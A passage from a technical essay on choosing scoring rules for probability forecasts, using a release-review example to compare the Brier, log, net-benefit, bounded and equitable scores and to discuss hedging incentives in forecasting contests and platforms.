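A proper score rewards this reviewer for honesty but may offer little reward for finding out more. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies an expert who forecasts a biased coin and can flip it beforehand at a fixed cost per flip. Every proper score gives the expert a reason to report the resulting estimate truthfully, but some give more reason than others to keep flipping.

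In the release example, such a reward can differ greatly from the value of the information. Suppose the developer pays one unit for each point by which a reviewer's total squared error falls below the base-rate forecast's 19.6. A's information would earn the reviewer 2.8 units and save the developer 260, while B's would earn 9.7 and save 190. A reviewer with time for only one of the two investigations would choose B's, even though A's is worth more to the developer.

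The remaining explanation is a justified correction. Suppose a reviewer picks out the same 100 candidates as A and makes the same forecasts for the other 900, but gives each of the 100 a 60% chance of an incident. Only 18 of them are bad. The reviewer has found 18 of the 20 bad candidates, but their Brier score is 0.0344, worse than the base-rate forecast's 0.0196. After seeing this record, the reviewer gives the next such group 18%. If the next 1,000 candidates turn out the same way, the Brier score improves to 0.0168. The reviewer is reporting a revised belief, not hedging. The developer's costs don't change, because 60% and 18% are both above the 5% threshold.

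The reviewer can also overcorrect. Cutting the 60% to 4% would still improve the Brier score a lot, from 0.0344 to 0.0187. But 4% is below the threshold, so the developer would release all 100 candidates and the cost would rise from 140 to 400.

Forecasts can also vary in ways unrelated to the outcomes, even when they aren't too bold on average. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe a method by Yates that measures this. It calculates the smallest variance the forecasts could have while keeping the same covariance with the outcomes, and treats the rest as noise. Removing some of this noise improves the Brier score. In the example, cutting forecasts of 60% to 18% reduces the noise from 0.0275 to 0.0024.

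### Rare events and the base-rate forecast

If an event has a base rate *b*, forecasting *b* every time gives a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 at a base rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10%, 0.0196 at 2% and 0.001 at 0.1%. A forecaster can therefore score 0.0196 on a 2% event by knowing only the base rate, but the score will look excellent to people used to comparing Brier scores with 0.25, which a constant forecast of 50% earns.

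The same forecast is perfectly calibrated, because 2% of the candidates cause incidents. The developer still loses 400 units, the same as if it never held a candidate, because the forecast never reaches the 5% threshold for holding one.

Other scores have the same problem if they compare forecasts with a coin flip. Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events. According to its *Scores FAQ*, always forecasting 50% earns a Baseline score of 0, and a perfect forecast earns 100. In the release example, always forecasting 2% would average about +86. The median score on the site's yes/no questions was +17 as of November 2023. Metaculus acknowledges that its baseline is "pretty easy to beat", and for rare events a forecaster can beat it by a wide margin without knowing anything about the particular case.

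### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Murphy published a way to split the Brier score that separates calibration from the ability to tell cases apart. Put all cases with the same forecast into one group. Group *k* contains a share *w*ₖ of the cases, its forecast is *f*ₖ, and the event occurs in a fraction *o*ₖ of it. The mean squared error within the group is

*o*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ)² + (1 − *o*ₖ)*f*ₖ² = (*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ).

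This is the identity that shows the Brier score is proper, with the observed frequency in place of the belief. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + Σ *w*ₖ*o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ).

Write ō for the base rate, which is the weighted average of the *o*ₖ. The last sum equals ō − Σ *w*ₖ*o*ₖ². The variance of the group frequencies is Σ *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − ō)² = Σ *w*ₖ*o*ₖ² − ō², and using this to replace Σ *w*ₖ*o*ₖ² gives

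Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The three terms are calibration error, resolution and outcome uncertainty. Calibration error is zero if events happen as often as forecast. Resolution is zero if every group has the same frequency of events, and a higher value is better, which is why it has a minus sign. Outcome uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast and doesn't depend on the forecaster. (Merkle and Hartman call resolution "discrimination" and add up the errors on both answers, so their values for a yes/no question are twice these.)

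Outcome uncertainty is 0.0196 for everyone in the release example:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate forecast | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 400 |
| A | 0 | 0.0028 | 0.0168 | 140 |
| B | 0 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 210 |
| A's groups, 60% instead of 18% | 0.0176 | 0.0028 | 0.0344 | 140 |
| A's groups, 4% instead of 18% | 0.0020 | 0.0028 | 0.0187 | 400 |

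The rows that use A's groups all have the same resolution, because changing a group's forecast affects only the calibration error. Shrinking forecasts therefore can't create skill. It can destroy skill if both groups end up with the same forecast, because they then merge into one group and resolution falls to zero.

B has more than three times A's resolution but still leads to the higher cost. Resolution depends on the square of each group's distance from the base rate, so the ten candidates B is certain about account for 0.0096 of its 0.0097. That certainty is of little use when the decision threshold is 5%.

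The terms are harder to estimate with real forecasts, which take many different values. The analyst usually has to sort the forecasts into bins and replace each forecast with a value for its bin. Merkle and Hartman illustrate this with ten bins, so that forecasts between 0 and 10% become 5% and those between 10% and 20% become 15%. These bins are far too wide for rare events. A's forecasts of 0.22% would become 5%, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would appear to have a calibration error of 0.0021, almost as large as A's resolution. The forecasts for the 900 safest candidates would also exactly equal the developer's threshold.

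Narrow bins have a different problem. Merkle and Hartman cite work by Ferro and Fricker showing that the estimates are biased, and the bias can be large. Suppose a reviewer has no skill, but their forecasts vary slightly around 2% and fall into 50 bins of 20 candidates each. By chance, some bins will contain an incident or two and most will contain none. This variation alone gives the reviewer an expected resolution of about 0.001, a third of A's. Calibration error rises by about the same amount, so the Brier score hardly changes and doesn't reveal the problem.

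The decomposition also assumes that the cases are all of one kind. A base rate is meaningful for release candidates, but a tournament might include questions about elections, epidemics and oil prices, and the share of those that resolve "yes" depends mostly on their wording.

### Prizes, rankings and participation rules

Even under a strictly proper score, a forecaster competing for a prize may care more about the chance of finishing first than about the expected score, and the report that maximizes that chance can differ from what the forecaster believes.

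In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) analyze a contest in which two people forecast a single event and the better Brier score wins. One player knows that the chance is 30% and the other knows nothing. The uninformed player should report 0% or 100% at random. The informed player should report 0%, which wins 60% of the time, whereas an honest 30% would win only half the time. So the Brier score, though strictly proper, leads to the same misreport here as absolute error.

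Monroe and colleagues prove that this problem can persist in a contest with many events, contrary to what forecasters had generally assumed. In their model, each event has the same known degree of uncertainty, but only one forecaster knows which outcome is more likely, so the others believe 50%. If the others report roughly what they believe, the informed forecaster does better by reporting halfway between their belief and 50% than by reporting close to their belief, however many events there are. With a belief of 90% and at least 32 events, reporting 70% is better than any set of reports that stays, on average, within about 4 percentage points of the belief.

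A forecaster who is 60% sure of the likelier outcome in each of 100 events can report 60% honestly or hedge by reporting 55%. The honest forecaster beats rivals who report 50% if more than 55 events go the likelier way, which has a probability of 84.5% (counting a tie as half a win). The hedger beats them if at least 53 do, which has a probability of about 94%. Hedging raises the chance of winning because it reduces the forecaster's expected lead by a quarter but halves the random variation in it.

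With 1,000 events, however, the honest forecaster would win more than 99.9% of the time. The incentive to hedge never quite disappears in this model, but it soon becomes tiny as the number of events grows. The proof also covers only the quadratic score and one informed forecaster facing uninformed rivals, and it doesn't show how those rivals would respond to a hedge. Nobody has worked out the equilibrium for larger contests.

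Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters will be approximately honest if they are close in skill and sufficiently unsure of each other's reports. Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration when several good forecasters compete, because each has to beat the luckiest of the others. They think this situation is more typical, and some contest winners have said they exaggerated. A developer who runs a contest should therefore worry at least as much about forecasts that are too extreme as about ones that stay too close to the base rate. The contest may still identify the best forecaster, as Monroe and colleagues conjecture but don't prove, even if the winner's probabilities are not safe to use.

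Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, looked for incentives to distort forecasts on three public sites: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. They simulated a five-question tournament under Metaculus's rules in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 others. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% of the time when it distorted its forecasts on two questions. If skill played no part, it would finish there 9.7% of the time. Distorting a single forecast helped much less once a tournament had about ten questions.

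They found a larger distortion in how Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell handled time. Both sites averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the result by the share of the question's duration in which the forecaster took part. If a question closed early, the sites counted only the days before it closed as its duration.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that something happens after two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as "no" after a year. A forecaster reports *p* for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, the first two weeks are the entire score. If it doesn't, they are 2/52 of it. The expected score is

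0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²,

which is lowest at *p* = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% should report 74%. If those two weeks had a weight of 2/52 in both cases, the best report would be 10% again.

This is a big incentive, but there is little evidence that people followed it. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's forecast started suspiciously high. They don't think anyone did this on purpose. The company Good Judgment told them it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during an earlier US government tournament, where other participants voted to keep the rule.

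Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing which questions to answer. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 will, on average, worsen it by answering any question with a true chance between 10% and 90%, even if they know that chance exactly. They would do better to pick questions about rare events, where forecasting the base rate gives an expected score close to zero.

The platforms have changed unevenly since 2021:

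- Metaculus replaced its tournament rule in March 2024. It now adds up each person's Peer scores, which compare their log score with everyone else's, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, applied this to past tournaments and found that the top forecaster's average share would fall from 41% under the previous rule to 21%. The site also hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions, so that people can't simply copy it. It did not have the early-closing flaw in 2021 and still doesn't.
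- Good Judgment Open still multiplies by participation, according to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023. Participation there means the percentage of "possible days" with an active forecast. The FAQ doesn't say whether the days after an early close count as possible, and the flaw depends on exactly that.
- CSET-Foretell became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* of September 2024 still describe relative Brier scores as the basis of most rankings. RAND has since ended the programme and kept only an archive.

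Metaculus describes its new rule as "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. The arithmetic supports this. If a forecaster's Peer score has mean μ and variance σ² on each of *n* independent questions, the expected square of the sum is *n*²μ² + *n*σ². The second term rewards taking risks, but the first grows faster as questions are added, so in a long tournament a good forecaster does best by raising the mean, which requires honest reports. In a short tournament, or for someone whose mean is close to zero, taking risks can still help, especially because a negative sum earns no prize, the same as a sum of zero. The rule also doesn't solve the problem of forecasters who care about their rank and not the money.

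### Checking a suspected hedge

The developer should work out what the reviewer stands to gain before looking at any scores. Under a strictly proper score with no prize or ranking, hedging lowers the reviewer's expected score, so a row of 2% forecasts is more likely to come from ignorance than from hedging. If the payment depends on absolute error, the reviewer has a strong incentive to misreport.

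The next check is the spread of the forecasts. A's forecasts have a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, while always forecasting the base rate gives a standard deviation of zero. A narrow spread justifies a closer look, but it can't show whether the reviewer is holding back information or has none. A wide spread doesn't prove skill either, because random numbers can produce one.

Resolution shows whether the spread in forecasts corresponds to different incident rates. Small groups inflate it, so the developer should shuffle the outcomes among the candidates many times and check how often the shuffled resolution is at least as high as the real one. A hedge that keeps the groups separate doesn't change resolution. If A privately believed 18% and reported 4%, resolution would stay at 0.0028. Calibration would be poor, because 18% of a group forecast at 4% would cause incidents, but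 it would be just as poor for an honest reviewer who had overcorrected.

The next check is to compare the Brier score with that of a constant forecast. The constant should be a base rate from earlier cases, because a reviewer could not have known the test set's own rate in advance. A beats a constant 2% forecast by 0.0028, with a standard error of about 0.0013 over 1,000 candidates. Over 200 candidates, with only four or so incidents, the standard error would be as large as the lead, so failing to beat the constant would be weak evidence against A. The comparison can also mislead with plenty of data. The reviewer who said 60% scores much worse than the constant but still saves the developer 260 units.

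The final check compares the loss at the decision threshold with the lowest loss possible without a forecast, which here is 400 units, from never holding. This check matters most to the developer, but it detects misreports poorly. If A believed 18% and reported 6%, the developer would hold the same candidates and incur the same loss of 140 units. The false report would hurt only someone whose threshold lay between 6% and 18%. The result also depends on a few incidents, since one more bad candidate slipping through would raise the loss by about 20 units.

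Scores alone can't show what a forecaster believes. If one reviewer knows nothing and another has all of A's information, but both report 2% for every candidate, their records are identical and none of these checks can tell them apart. The developer needs other evidence, such as notes the reviewer made before forecasting. The developer could also remove the prize or switch to a strictly proper score, then ask for forecasts on new candidates. If these forecasts are more spread out and have higher resolution, hedging becomes the more likely explanation for the old ones, unless the reviewer has learned more in the meantime.

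## Choosing a scoring rule that fits the decision

Strictly proper scores remove the reward for hedging, but they don't always rank forecasters in the same order. The Brier and log scores both rank B above A, even though the developer loses 210 units by following B and 140 by following A. Because every proper score averages decision losses over thresholds, choosing a score means choosing which thresholds count. That choice is easier for a developer who knows how much loss a hold and an incident each cause.

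### One known threshold

A developer with a fixed 5% threshold can use the total cost itself as the score. Two rescaled versions of it are common.

Doctors use net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. In the notation of *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, it is the share of cases that are hits minus the share that are false alarms, with the false alarms multiplied by the odds at the threshold. At 5% the odds are 1/19, so A's net benefit is 18/1,000 − (82/1,000)/19 = 0.0137. B has ten hits and no false alarms, which gives 0.0100. A's forecasts are therefore worth as much as catching 13.7 bad candidates per 1,000 with no false alarms at all. (Dividing Peirce's average profit by the profit from one hit gives the same number.)

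Meteorologists use relative economic value, which is the saving from a forecast divided by the saving from perfect foresight, both measured against the best policy without a forecast. That policy costs 400 units, using A costs 140, and perfect foresight costs 20, so A's relative economic value is (400 − 140)/(400 − 20) = 0.68.

| | Total cost | Net benefit | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
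| Always hold | 1,000 | −0.0316 | −1.58 |
| Never hold | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 210 | 0.0100 | 0.50 |
| A | 140 | 0.0137 | 0.68 |
| Perfect foresight | 20 | 0.0200 | 1 |

All three measures give the same ranking, but their zero points can differ. Net benefit is zero for never acting, while relative economic value is zero for the better of the two constant policies. If an incident caused a loss of 100 units, the threshold would be 1%, and always holding would have a lower expected loss than never holding. Even B's lower forecast, 1.01%, would exceed the threshold, so the developer would hold every candidate. B's net benefit would be 0.0101, which looks useful, but its relative economic value would be zero because the developer could do the same without B.

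These scores are proper but not strictly proper. With a 5% threshold, the developer holds a candidate whether the reviewer reports 6% or 90%, so a reviewer who believes 6% loses nothing by reporting 90%. The false report does no harm while the costs stay the same. But if an incident turned out to cost only 5 units, the threshold would rise to 20%, and the developer would hold the candidate needlessly because of the false 90%.

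The developer can close this gap by adding a small multiple of the Brier score to the decision loss. The sum is strictly proper because no report has a lower expected decision loss than an honest one, and every other report has a worse expected Brier score. Measured in incident losses per candidate, the decision loss at 5% is 0.0060 for A and 0.0095 for B, while their Brier scores are 0.0168 and 0.0099. A still scores better than B on the sum as long as the multiplier is below about 0.5.

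Everything so far assumes that the developer can hold as many candidates as it likes. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) separates independent decisions like these from those that share a fixed quota, such as a hospital's intensive-care beds. With a quota, the relevant number is how many bad cases are among those the decision-maker can act on. If the developer had room for only ten holds, B would find ten bad candidates, while ten picks from A's upper group would find 1.8 on average. With room for 100 holds, A would find 18 and B about 11. A overtakes B at about 58 holds, so a developer with a quota needs to know its size before choosing a forecaster.

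### A range of thresholds

Suppose the developer knows only that an incident is 10 to 50 times as bad as a hold. The threshold is then between 2% and 10%. The Brier score covers this range along with every other threshold from 0% to 100%.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers made a prominent objection to this in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. They imagine a disease that affects 20% of patients, is fatal if missed and is easy to treat. One test catches 95% of cases but flags half of healthy patients. The other catches 50% of cases and flags 5% of healthy patients. A doctor should prefer the first test, because a miss is much worse than an unnecessary treatment. Yet if a positive result counts as a forecast of 100% and a negative result as 0%, the second test has the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41. If each result instead counts as a forecast of the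 actual chance of disease given that result, the gap narrows, but the second test still scores better, 0.117 against 0.139. Net benefit at a 5% threshold favors the first test, 0.169 against 0.098.

The last comparison is slightly unfair to the second test. A patient who tests negative on it still has an 11.6% chance of having the disease, so a well-informed doctor with a 5% threshold would treat that patient too. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.158, which is still below 0.169, so the objection still holds.

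Assel and colleagues found the same problem with badly calibrated models. A model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at a 5% risk threshold (0.158 against 0.148).

Flores and colleagues reply that the problem is the range of thresholds, not the averaging. They propose a bounded Brier score, which averages the decision loss only over thresholds that the user considers plausible. When they recomputed the examples of Assel and colleagues, the bounded score's rankings closely matched those from net benefit at a 5% threshold.

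For a range of 2% to 10%, the calculation has four steps:

1. Raise every forecast below 2% to 2%, and lower every forecast above 10% to 10%.
2. Add up the squared errors. The totals are 17.68 for A and 18.10 for B.
3. Subtract the total for perfect foresight after the same adjustment, which means 10% for every bad candidate and 2% for every harmless one. That total is 16.59.
4. Divide by the width of the range, 0.08, and halve the result.

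This gives 6.8 for A and 9.4 for B, in incident losses per 1,000 candidates. (Flores and colleagues state the formula without the halving, but their proof ends with twice the average loss. The factor doesn't affect any ranking.) These figures leave out the 20 holds that would be necessary even with perfect foresight. Those holds add 1.2 incident losses on average over the range, bringing the average totals to 8.0 for A and 10.6 for B.

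Another option is a bounded log score, which gives more weight to the lower thresholds within the range. Its values are 6.0 for A and 9.5 for B. The exact limits matter little here. With the lower limit fixed at 2%, A stays ahead until the upper limit reaches about 15.8%.

Flores and colleagues show a reversal with real data on breast cancer risk. Medical guidelines differ on when to recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen, with proposed risk thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Three of the models the researchers compared had Brier scores of 0.0263, while a fourth, trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had a much worse score of 0.0415. But the fourth model did better on the bounded Brier score between 1.66% and 3%, scoring 18% lower than the others. The result comes from a single dataset and a model built for those thresholds. It shows that a developer can gain by training a model for a range of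 thresholds, but not how often a reversal would occur by chance.

An alternative is to average net benefit over the range, but this can change which model ranks first. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that net benefit and the loss behind the Brier score always choose the same model at any one threshold, but can disagree when averaged over several. Net benefit treats a hit as worth the same to every user, whereas the Brier loss treats an unprotected event as costing every user the same, which makes a hit worth less to someone whose precaution is expensive. Averaging net benefit therefore gives a threshold *t* an extra weight of 1/(1 − *t*) relative to averaging the Brier loss. Between 2% and 10% this weight varies by only 9%, so the choice of average seldom matters for rare and costly events. It changes the ranking of A and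 B only when they are nearly tied, as they are over a range of 2% to 15.75%, where A is narrowly ahead on average loss and B on average net benefit.

Bounded scores are proper but not strictly proper, since they give forecasts of 10% and 100% the same score. A developer who believes the threshold is low but can't name an upper limit can give every threshold some weight, with more on the low ones. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) gives a rule that weights each threshold by 1/*t*. For a forecast of *q*, the penalty is *q* if no event follows and *q* − 1 − ln *q* if one does. The rule is strictly proper and gives penalties of 0.043 for A, 0.046 for B and 0.078 for the base-rate forecast. So a strictly proper score can rank A first without anyone fixing a threshold, although the margin is small.

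*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) suggests an equivalent rule for earthquake forecasting, where the correct probability is usually below one in a million. Such rules must exclude forecasts of exactly 0%, because the penalty is infinite if the event happens.

Elliott and colleagues think of the weights as a population of users. When a country decides whether to admit an imported species that could become invasive, wrongly calling it safe may be devastating for consumers, while wrongly calling it dangerous mostly hurts the importer. A score with symmetric weights counts both groups equally. The developer's choice of weights is political in the same way, because the developer bears the burden of a hold while other people may suffer much of the harm from an incident, and whose losses should count can't be settled by calculation.

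Statistical power is another argument for keeping the ordinary log score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) reports simulated tests that compared a correct forecast distribution with a slightly wrong one. Scores that concentrated on extreme outcomes were no better at identifying the correct forecast than the unweighted log score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. If one of two fully specified distributions is true, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to all the observed outcomes, and the difference in log scores is the logarithm of that ratio. But the lemma doesn't help the developer choose between A and B. Both are calibrated but use different information, so neither is the one true forecast, and more data would only make B's lead on the log score more certain.

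### Giving the base-rate forecast a score of zero

Raw scores are hard to compare across tests with different base rates, so forecasters often use a skill score. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of a forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast. If the reference is the base-rate forecast, which has a Brier score of 0.0196, A's skill score is 0.15 and B's is 0.49. Rescaling doesn't change their order, so the skill score is as misleading for this developer as the Brier score.

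According to *Who has the best probabilities?*, the skill score also becomes improper if the reference is a forecast other than 50% and is scored on the actual events. The denominator then depends on the outcomes, so the same error counts for more in some samples than in others.

Suppose a reviewer believes that each of 100 candidates has an independent 2% chance of causing an incident, and the developer calculates the skill score using the sample's own base rate as the reference. Samples with few incidents have a small denominator, which magnifies the penalty for forecasts that were too high. If the developer discards samples with no incidents, for which the score is undefined, the constant report with the highest expected score is about 1.7%, not 2%. With 1,000 candidates it is about 1.9%. The distortion is modest, and the developer can avoid it by fixing the denominator in advance from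 earlier cases. The skill score is then a linear function of the Brier score and is strictly proper.

In 1994 Winkler proposed another solution, an asymmetric rule that is zero for the base-rate forecast whatever happens. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for trained models that predict whether a language model will succeed or fail at a task, gives the version built on the Brier score. For base rate *c*, forecast *q* and outcome *y* (1 or 0), it is

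[(*c* − *y*)² − (*q* − *y*)²]/*D*,

where *D* is *c*² if *q* is at or below *c*, and (1 − *c*)² if *q* is above it. Higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 1. According to *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), Winkler proved that such a rule is strictly proper for any fixed *c* if the score underneath it is strictly proper. He tried it on rain forecasts for 20 US cities from 1966 to 1983, as *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) reports.

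With *c* = 2%, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.25. This is the order the developer wants, but it comes from the wrong candidates. Of A's 714 points over 1,000 candidates, 711 come from the 900 low forecasts. The 100 candidates at 18%, which produce the whole saving, contribute fewer than 3.

This happens because the rule divides by 0.02² below the base rate of 2% and by 0.98² above it, so each threshold below 2% gets 2,401 times the weight of one above it. The developer's threshold of 5% therefore has little effect on the score. If A's 900 low forecasts were 2% instead of 0.22%, its Winkler score would fall from 0.71 to 0.003, far below B's, but the cost to the developer would stay at 140.

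A's score is also fragile, since one more incident among the 900 would cut it from 0.71 to 0.62. Winkler's rule therefore suits people who want to know how well a forecaster identifies safer-than-average cases. It makes base-rate forecasts comparable across samples, but it doesn't measure the value of a warning.

### Yes/no forecasts

Gandin and Murphy defined equitable scores in 1992, also to give unskilled forecasts a common score. A score is equitable if every constant forecast, and every forecast made at random, has the same expected score. Accuracy fails this test, since never holding scores 98% and always holding scores 2%. Peirce's score passes because always forecasting a tornado and never forecasting one both score zero, while Finley's forecasts score 0.52. Medical writers call Peirce's score the Youden index, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) contrasts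 it with measures of usefulness.

Equitability fixes the best threshold at the base rate, *s*, however harmful each kind of mistake is. Flagging a case that has probability *p* of being positive adds an amount proportional to *p*/*s* to the expected Peirce score and subtracts one proportional to (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*), so flagging raises the score on average whenever *p* is above *s*. The best threshold is therefore about 1.8% for Finley's tornadoes and 2% for release candidates.

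At the developer's 5% threshold, Peirce's score is 0.82 for A and 0.50 for B, which matches the ranking by cost. But suppose 100 candidates each had a 3% chance of causing an incident. Holding them would cost 100 units and prevent an expected loss of 60, so the developer should release them. But holding them would raise Peirce's score by 0.05, because it would catch 15% of the bad candidates and flag only 10% of the harmless ones.

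*On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) proves that this is a general limit. A score based on a single threshold is equitable only if that threshold matches the base rate. The paper also shows that a score for probabilities can be both proper and equitable, which earlier work had seemed to rule out. But for a yes/no event, such a score can depend only on whether the forecast is above or below the base rate. If any other threshold counted, constant forecasts on either side of it would have different expected losses, and an equitable score must give them the same expected loss.

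Taggart and Loveday focus mainly on rainfall, where researchers now use an equitable score called SEEPS to compare physical and machine-learning weather models. They show that, for the same beliefs about tomorrow's rain, the forecast that scores best can be much wetter in a dry climate than in a wet one. A model's score can therefore be improved by shifting its forecasts towards those that score better, without any new information about the weather. Similarly, a release reviewer trying to maximize Peirce's score would have to change the cut-off whenever the base rate changed, even if a hold and an incident each did the same harm as before.

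Machine-learning papers use proper scores less often than other yes/no scores. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes/no classifiers reported accuracy, and fewer than 15% reported proper scores.

Another popular score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of events caught). Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, compared tests for a cancer in which a miss could be fatal, and F1 was highest for a test that raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases. A and B show the same problem. At the 5% threshold, A has a precision of 18% and a recall of 90%, so its F1 is 0.30. B has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, so its F1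 is 0.67. F1 doesn't account for how much harm an incident does, so it would favour B by the same margin even if an incident did a thousand units of harm.

### Paying reviewers to investigate

If scores also determine reviewers' pay, the developer has to consider how much reviewers will investigate before forecasting. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2022), Li, Hartline and colleagues look for the proper scoring rule that gives forecasters the strongest incentive to investigate when each payment is capped.

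For a single probability, the best rule has only two levels. With a base rate of 2% and payments between 0 and 1 unit, one version works like this:

- A reviewer who forecasts more than 2% receives 1 unit if an incident follows and nothing otherwise.
- A reviewer who forecasts less than 2% receives 0.0204 units if no incident follows and nothing otherwise.

A reviewer who knows only the base rate expects 0.02 units per candidate from either answer, so guessing earns nothing extra. Over 1,000 candidates, A's information raises the expected total by 16.3 units, and B's raises it by 10.0. A payment of 1 minus the squared error has the same limits, but it would raise the total by only 2.8 units for A's information and 9.7 for B's. The two-level rule therefore gives a reviewer nearly six times as much incentive to do A's investigation as the squared-error payment does.

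In exchange, the developer gets less detail. Like Peirce's score, the rule depends only on which side of the base rate the forecast falls, so a reviewer has no reason to distinguish 3% from 90%, and the developer would not know which flagged candidates were above the 5% threshold. If the costs are known, it is simpler to pay the reviewer a fixed share of the saving. At 5% of the saving, A would earn 13 units and B 9.5, so a reviewer choosing between the two investigations would choose the one worth more to the developer. But this payment varies more from one set of candidates to the next, because a single missed incident costs the reviewer a full unit.

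### Extra penalties for wrong calls

Developers who use a score to decide which version of a classifier to keep during training may dislike one that can rank a wrong classification above a right one. The Brier score can do this when there are three or more classes. Suppose a classifier gives 40% to the true class and 30% to each of two others. It picks the right class, and its squared errors add up to 0.54. If it gives 49% to the true class and 51% to one of the others, it picks the wrong class, but its squared errors add up to 0.52, which is a better score because lower is better.

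Earlier work by Ahmadian and colleagues proposed adding a fixed penalty to every wrong call, so that every right call scores better than every wrong one. In *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) works out how large the penalty has to be. With *k* classes, the Brier score, where lower is better, can be as high as 1 − 1/*k* for a right call and as low as ½ for a wrong one. Any penalty above the difference, ½ − 1/*k*, is enough. The earlier penalty was four times this difference for three classes and about twice it for twenty. For a yes/no event the difference is zero, so the Brier score already separates right calls from wrong ones at a 50% cut-off.

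The penalized score can still be strictly proper, because counting errors is itself a proper score. But the penalty makes it more like accuracy by treating every wrong call as equally bad, so it is useful only to someone who sees errors that way and will act on the most likely class. In the release example, a penalty of 0.1 for each wrong call at a 50% cut-off would add 0.002 to A's Brier score and 0.001 to B's, increasing B's lead.

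There is little evidence that the penalty helps even then. Ahmadian tested whether larger penalties led to choosing better classifiers, as measured by the F1 score averaged over classes. The average rose with the penalty in four settings with ten classes, but the rise wasn't distinguishable from noise, and it didn't appear in a fifth setting with 47 classes.

### Scoring only the cases where the event happened

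After a disaster, people look back at who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues point to the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, although the Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. A developer that reviews forecasts only after incidents is likewise judging them only on the cases where something went wrong.

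Among the 20 bad candidates, A's average Brier score is 0.70 and B's is 0.49. A forecaster who gives every candidate a 100% chance of being bad gets a perfect score of 0 on those 20, but acting on those forecasts means holding all 1,000 candidates, at a cost of 1,000 units.

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In one simulation, they compared a forecaster who knew the correct distribution with an "extremist" who had the same information but deliberately forecast values 2.5 units too high, on a scale where outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all cases, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the correct forecast and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. The same happened when they scored the full probability distributions. The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are, and when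 the available information nearly determines them, the correct forecast does better even on the extreme cases.

Giving events extra weight is a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose the developer counts squared errors on bad candidates 19 times, because a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A reviewer who believes the chance of an incident is *p* then gets the best expected score by reporting 19*p*/(19*p* + 1 − *p*). A belief of 5% becomes a report of 50%, and a belief of 18% becomes 81%. A developer who knows this can still make the right decisions by holding every candidate with a report above 50%, but anyone who reads the reports as probabilities will greatly overestimate the danger.

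The remedy is to weight the score by threshold instead of by outcome. For forecasts of a quantity such as rainfall or temperature, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that emphasize the extreme part of the scale but still use every case. In their simulation, such a score gave the correct forecast 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. For a yes/no event, a bounded score serves the same purpose. The developer can also safely evaluate a subset chosen by forecast, such as all candidates above 10%, because it includes false alarms as well as incidents.

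### Matching the score to the situation

For cost, loss and penalty scores in this table, lower is better. For the others, higher is better.

| Situation | Suitable score | A | B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known threshold (5%) | Total cost, net benefit or relative economic value | 140 units | 210 units | Ignores differences between forecasts on the same side of the threshold |
| Threshold somewhere from 2% to 10% | Bounded Brier score | 6.8 | 9.4 | Ignores differences outside the range |
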